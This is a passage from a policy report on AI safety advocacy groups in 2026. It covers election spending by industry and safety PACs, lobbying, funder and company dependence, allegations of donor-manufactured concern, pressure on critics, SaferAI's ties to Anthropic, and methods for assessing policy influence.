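The Pro-Human AI Coalition avoids this conflict by making a much broader demand. Its founders include Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which promotes people's control over their data, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations sit on its steering committee with Mila, Omidyar Network and Ergo Impact. Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Atlantic Council and AISA.

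Almost anyone could support safe and fair AI, which helps explain how the coalition attracted such varied members. It also means the coalition has no single request that a government could grant or refuse. Its programmes are more specific, covering shared work on policy, the design of AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, public messages, and markets for better products.

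The programme on other countries clearly suits AISA and could bring it useful contacts. But the coalition's slogan, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition", is campaign language. Officials who welcomed AISA as a technical adviser might wonder whether it had become a campaign group, particularly in countries that are trying to attract large technology companies. Before joining such a coalition, a regional organisation should find out whether it can opt out of individual statements.

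### How much money went into the 2026 elections

The largest industry network is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, as well as Anna Brockman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

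Public First, represented by ARI co-founder Brad Carson, is the biggest spender on the safety side. It supports candidates from both parties and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Axios reported in June that Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million. The total had reached $40 million by November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

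Guardrails Alliance is newer and more combative. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reports that it started with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4).

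Curi puts the total for all safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million for the industry. After the election, Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) put spending by AI super PACs on both sides at $79 million, while Gage put it at $72.3 million.

| Total | What it measures | Date | Source |
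|---|---|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups | 29 September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $48 million | Spending on races by safety groups and individual donors | 14 October | Curi |
| $79 million | AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November | Stan |
| $72.3 million | AI super PAC spending in federal filings | 6 November | Gage |

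Adding these figures together, or treating the first two as opposing sides, would be misleading. The figures cover different dates, and the first measures gifts while the others mainly measure spending. They also overlap, because the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, includes Anthropic among the industry donors. Anthropic's gifts to Public First therefore count towards the $180 million. When Public First's committees spend that money on a candidate, it probably counts again towards the $48 million.

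On spending alone, however, safety groups and their populist allies were ahead. They spent $44.4 million of Gage's $72.3 million total, and the industry's groups spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, but that balance and the industry's spending together fall far short of the $140 million it had announced. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors never paid, since Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff revolted. Money for state races and general advertising may explain more of it.

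These totals exclude spending on state races. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google have both backed one focused on California's legislature.

### What happened in November

The most expensive contest came earlier, in June, when Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen added nearly $2 million through a separate super PAC. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a representative who shared its views.

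Results in the general election varied mainly by party:

| Network | Approach | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supports candidates in both parties who favour light regulation | Lost all three of its competitive races and won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Supports candidates in both parties who favour safeguards | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposes candidates it links to the AI industry | All five targets lost |
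| Tomorrow Together | Opposes similar candidates; led by Democratic strategists | All six targets lost |

Leading the Future's largest loss in these races was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. On the safety side, Public First's successful candidates included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won Pelosi's former San Francisco seat.

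Gage advises caution about the apparently perfect record of the two groups that opposed candidates. Most of their targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 Republican-held House seats. Both groups also opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the 11 victories involve ten candidates. Cryptocurrency groups helped Public First's main Republican success, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, by spending almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

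White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* why an overall win rate means little. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Groups can raise their win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, so funders should ask for the results in close races.

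Voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and in an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. These results give legislators a reason to act on data centres. They are weaker evidence of support for safety plans or incident reports, because a voter may oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills and have no view on frontier models.

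### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies lobby throughout the two years between elections. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, both company records (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's second-quarter total was about 26% higher than its first, so it spent roughly $3.5 million in the first half of the year. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's half-year spending exceeded its total for all of 2025.

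A charity with $1.2 million of qualifying spending could use up to $195,000 a year for lobbying. Anthropic spent about ten times that in three months. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and they sometimes want the same thing as safety groups, as they did on SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. But as the leaked bill showed, an ally with far more lobbyists can set the terms of a compromise before other groups have seen it.

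### The case for spending on elections

Supporters argue that safety groups have to spend because the industry already does. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the industry's super PACs are trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. This threat can work without much spending, because if one legislator loses a seat after writing an AI bill, others may decide not to write one, and there will be no record of the bills they abandoned.

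Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that cryptocurrency money had influenced most candidates' positions in 2024, and that the reason for donating to candidates in both parties was to keep AI companies from doing the same. On this view, a safety fund acts as insurance, because a legislator who expects opponents to spend $8 million on attacks is more likely to sponsor a bill if another group has promised a similar sum in support.

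Bores lost even though his supporters spent about twice as much as Leading the Future, which shows the limits of that insurance. But the industry's threat looks weaker than at the start of the year. Wiener won, Leading the Future lost its close races, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs were already changing their tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. Public anger about data centres may have done more to cause this than the safety groups' money.

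### The case against it

Election spending can tie AI safety to one party. Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion about AI and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". This may help Democrats win seats. But Leading the Future, which has its own reasons for urging compromise, is right that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a party with an ordinary majority still needs support from the other party.

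Public First tried to avoid the problem by supporting Republicans too, but most of those it backed lost. It now has more allies among Democrats than Republicans, although it never chose a side. Its strategy also conflicts with that of Guardrails Alliance. Public First needs some Republicans to see AI safety as their own cause, which becomes harder if Guardrails Alliance treats it as a reason to vote Democrat.

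A group can also end up spending against its allies. Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, over links to AI industry money. The campaign committee of Hispanic Democrats in Congress replied that Gomez had been fighting for AI safeguards. Some Democrats warned that attacking Democrats could elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. Guardrails could argue that its threat deters candidates from taking industry money only if it applies to both parties. Gomez lost, so other Democrats may refuse industry money, but some may also be less willing to work with the group on a bill.

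Elections are also expensive. The $15 million that Public First spent on one losing candidate is roughly what the European AI & Society Fund has given in total to more than 60 organisations since 2020. The same money could have paid for years of work on state bills, which have so far produced the clearest results.

Most of the organisations in this field are US charities or are based abroad, so they could not follow Public First's example. Foreign organisations such as AISA cannot legally spend any money on American elections. Both kinds of organisation can still give a new legislator's office a well-drafted bill, and more than 40 newly elected members will soon be looking for bills to introduce.

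## Keeping independence from funders, companies and governments

An organisation can come to depend on one large donor, donors who own shares in AI companies, companies that give it access or contracts, or the government of the country where it works. In 2026 these ties became a political issue in the United States. Allies of President Trump accused AI safety groups of spreading fear on behalf of a few rich people, and the groups accused the industry of organising the attacks. Both sides have found real money and connections, but neither has shown that these explain public opinion about AI.

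### Dependence on donors

A donor who provides most of a group's budget can change its work by not renewing a grant. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned article on AI safety funding, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Part of the fall may be an accounting effect, because American non-profits usually record a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets, enough for a little over two more years at that rate. Few organisations have reserves that large, and most would have to start cutting staff within months.

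Groups that fear such a loss may choose projects to suit the donor. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, complained of "effectively one big funder" after Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request. One refusal does not show bias, especially as AI companies had started to offer similar tools. A bigger concern is that Coefficient Giving now also looks for gaps in the field and recruits founders to fill them, so it influences which organisations exist.

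A group may lack independence from its donor if its agenda changes whenever the donor publishes a new call for proposals, and neither its own research nor its members' views explain the change. Having published something its main donor disliked is some evidence of independence.

Donors who own AI shares create a different problem, because they gain when the companies do. If a foundation keeps 60% of its assets in one AI company and gives away a fixed percentage of its assets each year, its giving rises by 60% when the company's shares double. A group that depends on the foundation then has a reason to avoid damaging the company, even if nobody at the foundation mentions it. Stan similarly argues that outside scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny.

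In this case, the sign of influence would be uneven treatment, such as criticising a practice at OpenAI but ignoring it at Anthropic. A group agreeing with a company on policy is much weaker evidence. Jaan Tallinn, for example, worried about AI risk long before he invested in Anthropic, and a group may share that worry without caring about the investment.

### Dependence on companies and governments

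METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, shows that a group can become less dependent on one donor and still depend on companies. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2022. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR has since moved away from that funder, and its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts. But METR can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next.

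An evaluator in this position might soften its wording, delay publication or avoid tests that would embarrass the company. Outsiders can look for this by comparing its reports on companies that give it access with its reports on companies that don't. They should also ask who decides what goes into the published version. A company has good reason to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but if it can also remove conclusions, readers should treat the report as the company's own.

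A group that takes no company money could still depend on AI companies if its staff hope to work at one, such as Anthropic. Akash, who is in the AI safety field, argues in a set of posts called *Akash's Shortform* that people known for criticising the leading companies give up the chance to work at them. Strong criticism then comes mainly from people who have already ruled out such a job. This is one insider's impression, but it is plausible in a small field where researchers often move between non-profits and companies.

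A host government can pressure an organisation through contracts, registration, visas or invitations to meetings. The organisation may respond by choosing safe subjects or keeping its criticism private. For a regional body, one sign of this would be a series of reports that name failures in every country except the one where it has its office. Another would be conclusions that change after officials review a draft, without any new evidence.

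Critics can also use a group's links to government money to discredit it. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to METR partly because METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US federal government. The foundation, which campaigns against what it considers online censorship, expects AI evaluators to become political censors. Its article shows that some people have moved from work on disinformation to AI governance, but it doesn't show that METR's tests are politically biased.

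Government grants are not always independent of private donors. The US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, so a research group that sought one of these grants to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy might not have reduced that dependence by much.

### The charge that donors manufactured concern about AI

David Sacks made the best-known version of this charge in November 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups with effective altruist donors. The evidence was Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the donors and a comparison of public opinion, in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. Sacks attributed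 the American result to "propaganda money".

By September 2026 critics had shifted their focus from the donors to Anthropic. Crozier (2026) alleged in a Washington Examiner report, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Bass (2026) went further in a post on X and claimed that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll because Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, owned more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock. Bass offered no proof that METR received this money, and METR's move away from that source of funding counts against the claim.

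*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo by a political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House in the same month. The memo blamed effective altruism for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, among the people who built the movement's network. It also brought up abortion, veganism and the welfare of shrimp, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

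The accusers' strongest point is a family connection. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced the foundation's grants, but also found no mechanism that would prevent such influence. A foundation that funds most of a field should be able to show how it handles such a close connection.

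### What the accused say, and what the polls show

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also valued AI's benefits. Anthropic's leaders have mostly responded by distancing themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has denied being a member. These answers do little to settle a question about money and relationships, since people can have both without using the label.

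Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reply. Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of separate organisations that use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would presumably share their worry.

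Research on persuasion supports Adelstein on this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with 3,467 British adults who read about different harms from AI. Researchers assigned the harms at random and then measured how willing people were to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. (Signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, so the experiment is the better evidence.)

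Sacks's comparison with China is also weaker than it looks. The same percentages appear in Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, which took them from a multi-country Ipsos survey. Only 40% of Canadians and 36% of Dutch respondents saw more benefit than harm, so Americans were not unusual among rich Western countries. American donors might have had some influence in Canada and the Netherlands too, but wealth, trust in government and the job market are at least as likely to explain the difference from China.

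The timing also makes it harder to attribute the turn in public opinion to donors. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup that dates the turn to about February 2026, more than ten years after large donations for work on catastrophic risk began. Spending on public campaigns grew in 2026 and may have contributed, but by then data centres were also spreading into many more towns, where few nearby residents needed a foundation to inform them about noise or electricity bills.

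The movement still tries to shape public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering near San Francisco where advocates discussed how to spread warnings about extinction, with a panel of people skilled in explaining AI catastrophe to the public. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey people to find whatever message will turn them against AI. The British experiment could easily be used for that purpose. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about electricity bills, because that message tests better, misleads the audience about the reason for the campaign.

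Donor money has probably done more to bring catastrophic risk to the attention of officials and journalists than to make the public dislike AI. It pays for researchers, fellowships and briefings, which mostly reach people in capital cities.

Events in October also cast doubt on the idea of a single "Anthropic network". When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked, some of the bill's harshest critics came from the supposed network. They included Encode and Transformer, an AI news site published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass had accused of depending on Anthropic's money.

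### The counter-charge against the industry

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that the accusation applies equally to those making it. The article appeared on 25 September in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a non-profit that investigates AI companies. It covers the weeks after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the race to superintelligence in posts that were viewed more than 170 million times.

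Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the White House. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund such groups. But Johnston acknowledges that other prominent critics had no known industry ties, some had uncertain ones, and a few were on the political left. Johnston also accepts that well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and deserve scepticism.

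The method can show who took part but not whether anyone coordinated them. An unplanned reaction to a famous resignation would also produce a sudden rise in criticism. Because Johnston searched for accounts making these attacks, the collection cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Johnston also has an interest in the result, since the Midas Project is one of the groups under attack.

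Later findings support the counter-charge more firmly. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose any payment, but one carried an advertising label naming Build American AI, a group connected to the donors behind Leading the Future. The label is direct evidence for that post, but the case against the others depends on similarities between them.

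A company filing also links Sacks to one of the groups. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action are senior executives at Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded. Craft replied that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity. The $100 million the group had promised to spend on the midterms never appeared. Hashim writes for Transformer, so the article comes from the other side of the dispute, but anyone can check the filing.

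### OpenAI's subpoenas and other pressure on critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of abandoning its charitable mission, and several of the groups had opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI asked for their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its work on SB 53.

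Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly explained the demands. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and Kwon said that opposition from several groups at once raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups saw such allegations from OpenAI and Sacks as an attempt to intimidate critics. Encode's Nathan Calvin denied that Musk was behind the group's work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed discomfort.

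Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI asked, since a company facing a lawsuit may try to find out whether its opponent is paying for other people's briefs. It is much less convincing for the questions about SB 53, because a state bill on safety plans and incident reports had little to do with Musk's claims. Legal demands can be a routine cost for a large company, but a non-profit with five employees may have to stop work to search its emails and pay a lawyer.

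Encode faced another kind of pressure in April 2026, when it received questions from a "Michael Chen" who claimed to report for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no evidence that the reporter existed, and concluded that AI had written articles on the site that attacked the industry's critics. It also linked the site to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) retells the investigation. A small group should check who is asking before it answers written questions, particularly if they arrive with a headline already written.

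Local campaigners have faced accusations of foreign backing. After hundreds of people protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were working for China. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later admitted to having no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. A regional body with foreign donors would find such accusations harder to rebut, because the part about foreign funding would be true.

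Publishing a list of donors is an easy way to defend against most of these attacks. It would have let the groups quickly answer the question about their funding, though it would not have stopped OpenAI from sending subpoenas.

### SaferAI and the company its donor invested in

SaferAI is a non-profit that rates AI companies on how well they manage risk. It scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic has consistently come first. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who is also an observer on Anthropic's board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, according to the company's May 2021 funding announcement.

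SaferAI has a second connection through its advisory board, which includes an Anthropic researcher who advises on technical projects, including the ratings method. SaferAI has not published a conflict-of-interest policy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is a secondary source with no named author, and its figures for Coefficient Giving's spending contradict each other, so a funder should confirm the details with SaferAI before relying on them.

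The article says that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, and cites this as a sign that SaferAI's ratings are not simply friendly. But it lists only three scores, 2.2, 1.9 and the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which amount to two downgrades. The last score was also converted from a different scale, so a change of method may explain part of the second drop.

Lower scores do not rule out favouritism, because Anthropic stayed in first place, and customers and officials mostly want to know which company is safest. A rater could favour Anthropic by marking its rivals down a little further, or by giving extra weight to things Anthropic does well, such as publishing detailed safety policies. An adviser from Anthropic could influence the weighting in good faith, because they believe the company's own approach is right.

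Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House and ranked OpenAI first, whereas SaferAI ranked Anthropic first. The two ratings measured different things, so the result does not show that SaferAI is wrong, but it does show that Anthropic's first place depends on the choice of criteria.

There is no good evidence that SaferAI has favoured Anthropic. The best test would be for a team with no ties to either organisation to rescore Anthropic and its closest rivals from the same documents, which is possible because SaferAI publishes its method. If the ranking stayed the same, SaferAI would have much stronger evidence of its impartiality than two lower scores.

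### Safeguards

Donor lists can reveal conflicts of interest, though they don't remove them. They should give the amount, date and purpose of each grant. Lists for AI groups should also mention donors' large holdings in AI companies, because a reader who doesn't know about the shares will learn little from the name "Good Ventures" or "Jaan Tallinn".

**A cap on any one donor's share of income** limits the damage if that donor leaves, but small organisations find it hard to meet. A group with a $1 million budget that gets $600,000 from one foundation would have to raise its other income from $400,000 to $1.4 million to bring the foundation's share down to 30% and keep the whole grant. If its other income stayed the same, it could accept only about $171,000 from the foundation and would lose more than two-fifths of its budget. A new group could adopt the cap as a target for its third or fourth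 year. The cap should count related donors together, such as Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

**Refusing company money** is easy to explain and check, but a group needs to define what counts as company money. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away far more than most foundations own, and a group that refuses donations from the company may still accept them from its president. The group should also decide in advance whether to accept free computing, paid evaluations and grants from foundations whose wealth is mostly in AI shares. A strict rule would exclude much of the money available for work on catastrophic risk, so some groups will reasonably choose to accept such money and disclose it.

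**Conflict-of-interest rules** require people to declare their interests and stay out of decisions that those interests could affect. At a ratings body, for example, an adviser employed by Anthropic could comment on the general method but would take no part in choosing weights or scoring any company. Staff should declare shares in AI companies, close relatives who work at them, and any job application to a company they are assessing.

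**Separate review** means that someone unconnected to the donor checks the work before publication. An evaluator can also protect its independence through its contract. For example, the company could have 30 days to point out errors and confidential details, after which the evaluator would be free to publish its conclusions.

The table compares what is publicly known about these safeguards at three US and Asian organisations.

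| Safeguard | AI Safety Asia (regional) | AI Now Institute (public-interest) | Center for AI Safety (catastrophic-risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about donors | Two grants are public; no full list | Some funders, such as MacArthur, publish their grants | Coefficient Giving publishes its grants |
| Cap on one donor | None known | None known | None known |
| Company money | No known rule | Refuses it | No known rule |
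| Conflict-of-interest policy | None known | US charities report whether they have one | US charities report whether they have one |
| Outside review | Panellists commented on its country profiles | No general rule known | No general rule known |

AI Now has the clearest rule, which suits an organisation that campaigns for tighter control of the industry. But the rule does not protect it from the influence of the foundations that fund it, and a $2 million grant from MacArthur could matter as much to its budget as a company donation. The Center for AI Safety has been the most obviously dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy provided nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023, so a 30% cap on funding from any one donor would have forced it to find other donors or shrink.

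A donor can check in the two American charities' annual tax returns whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy and how they enforce it. AISA is harder to check because its place of registration is not public.

AISA has the simplest improvement to make. It could publish its own conflict-of-interest policy before any ministry asks for one, since it is an outside adviser and its own report recommends such rules for outside advisers.

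## Judging whether an organisation changed policy

Non-profits usually assess their own influence, often for funders who hope for good news. To check a claim of influence, a reader needs to know what changed and whether it would have changed anyway. In AI policy, the evidence often shows that a group asked for something and later got part of it, but it seldom shows that the request caused the change.

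### Activity, access, text and conduct

A claim of influence can refer to any of four levels of result:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Work the organisation did | The European AI & Society Fund supported 14 fellows in 2025 |
| Access | Contact with people who make decisions | A regulator speaks at a closed meeting |
| Text | A change in a law, policy or standard | A bill gains a duty to report incidents |
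| Conduct | A change in what governments or companies do | A company starts reporting incidents |

Access to policymakers does not guarantee a change in policy. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Large technology companies used their access to argue against rules for the most advanced models. The final Act still regulates those models, though the rules might have been stricter without the lobbying.

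A written promise may also change very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave companies an average score of 17% for securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies develop few models, so this commitment hardly applied to them. The scores also depend on public information, so a company with good but unpublished security would score badly.

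Even a high score would not prove that a commitment had worked, because the company might already have planned the same measures. The paper recommends that companies report after six months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. A funder could ask a non-profit for a similar report.

### Why it is hard to assign credit

Many groups often campaign for the same policy. About 80 organisations joined Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban several uses of biometric technology, which Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* calls the culmination of years of work by the campaign. If one of the 80 had never joined, the vote would probably have gone the same way. An evaluator can therefore study the campaign's influence but will struggle to divide it among the members.

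Officials may also agree with a group before it approaches them. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said that countries could find common ground on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A group that advised Singapore in October to support incident reporting could not claim to have changed the government's position.

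Private advice is hard to trace because it often leaves no public record. Australia received 510 written submissions to its 2023 consultation on responsible AI and also held roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 participants in total. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno report that they could not find out who took part because the government released no details. A study of the written submissions alone would miss what people said at the events.

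Influence on California's policy is also hard to trace through its consultation. The academics who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 received more than 60 responses to their draft report, at least a quarter of them from civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the responses but doesn't say who made each suggestion, which the feedback form had led respondents to expect. A group whose idea reached SB 53 through this report might be unable to prove it unless the group had published its own response.

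Influence can begin before anyone asks for a specific policy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the assumptions about AI in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. If witnesses convince senators that nobody can slow AI development, senators may never propose slowing it. The witnesses would then have had a large effect, but there would be no rejected amendment as evidence of it.

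### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs how officials reached a decision and tests rival explanations against dated documents and interviews. Some evidence can rule out an explanation. For example, a group cannot have caused a decision that officials made before they heard from it. Other evidence, such as an official's email saying that a clause came from a particular group, would be hard to explain unless that group had influenced the decision.

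A policy adopted soon after an organisation recommends it may already have been under way, as the ASEAN AI Safety Network shows. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reports that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. AISA's report with Brookings recommended formal cooperation on safety in August, seven months after the endorsement, and ASEAN adopted a declaration creating the network on 26 October, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

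The report therefore cannot have started the project, although it could have affected the details. AISA's roundtables began in September 2024, early enough for advice given there to have reached the ministers. To test that possibility, a researcher would need to ask the Malaysian officials where the idea came from and compare drafts from before and after August. (AISA's press release of March 2026 does not claim credit for the network.)

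Freedom-of-information requests can provide some of the missing documents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* summarises a 2023 investigation by Time, which obtained OpenAI's proposals from the European Commission and found several of them in the Parliament's version of the Act. This is better evidence of influence than a similarity between the Act and OpenAI's public statements, because it shows that officials had received the proposals. It doesn't show whether other companies had asked for the same changes or who put them in the text.

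Process tracing is the best of the three methods for establishing cause, but it is slow and covers only one decision at a time. It also relies on people's accounts, which their memories and motives can distort. For example, officials may play down outside help and campaigners may exaggerate it.

### Preference attainment

Preference attainment measures how much of what a group wanted appears in the outcome. A researcher lists the group's requests and scores each one against the final decision. The method can cover hundreds of groups, which makes it useful for comparing businesses with non-profits.

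The EU AI Act shows how much the choice of requests matters. A review by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, published in October by the European AI & Society Fund (2023), concluded that civil society had "helped establish important safeguards". The Center was an advocacy group, and the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. After the December deal, AlgorithmWatch credited civil society with the requirement to assess some high-risk systems for their effects on fundamental rights, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*.

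Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) describes what the assessments lacked. The table scores the same provision as four separate requests.

| Request | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A mandatory assessment | Included | 1 |
| A duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable | No explicit duty | 0 |
| A role for civil society and affected people | Removed late in the negotiations | 0 |
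| A public summary | Required in principle, with exceptions for police and migration authorities | 0.5 |

The total is 1.5 out of 4, or about 38%. A group that listed only the first request would score 100% for the same law. To prevent this, the evaluator should take the requests from a document that the group wrote before the decision. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* is useful here because it compared rights groups' recommendations with the text during the negotiations.

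How successful a group looks also depends on how much it asked for. Suppose a draft law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and one group asks for 3 days while another asks for 7. If the final law sets the limit at 7 days, the first group got 67% of the reduction it wanted (8 of 12 days) and the second got 100%. But the first group may have had more influence, because its tougher demand could have made 7 days look like a compromise.

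A high score does not prove influence, because a group can get what it wants by luck or by asking for something officials had already planned. The method can also underrate defensive work, because a group that prevents a harmful amendment may have achieved a great deal even though the text stays the same.

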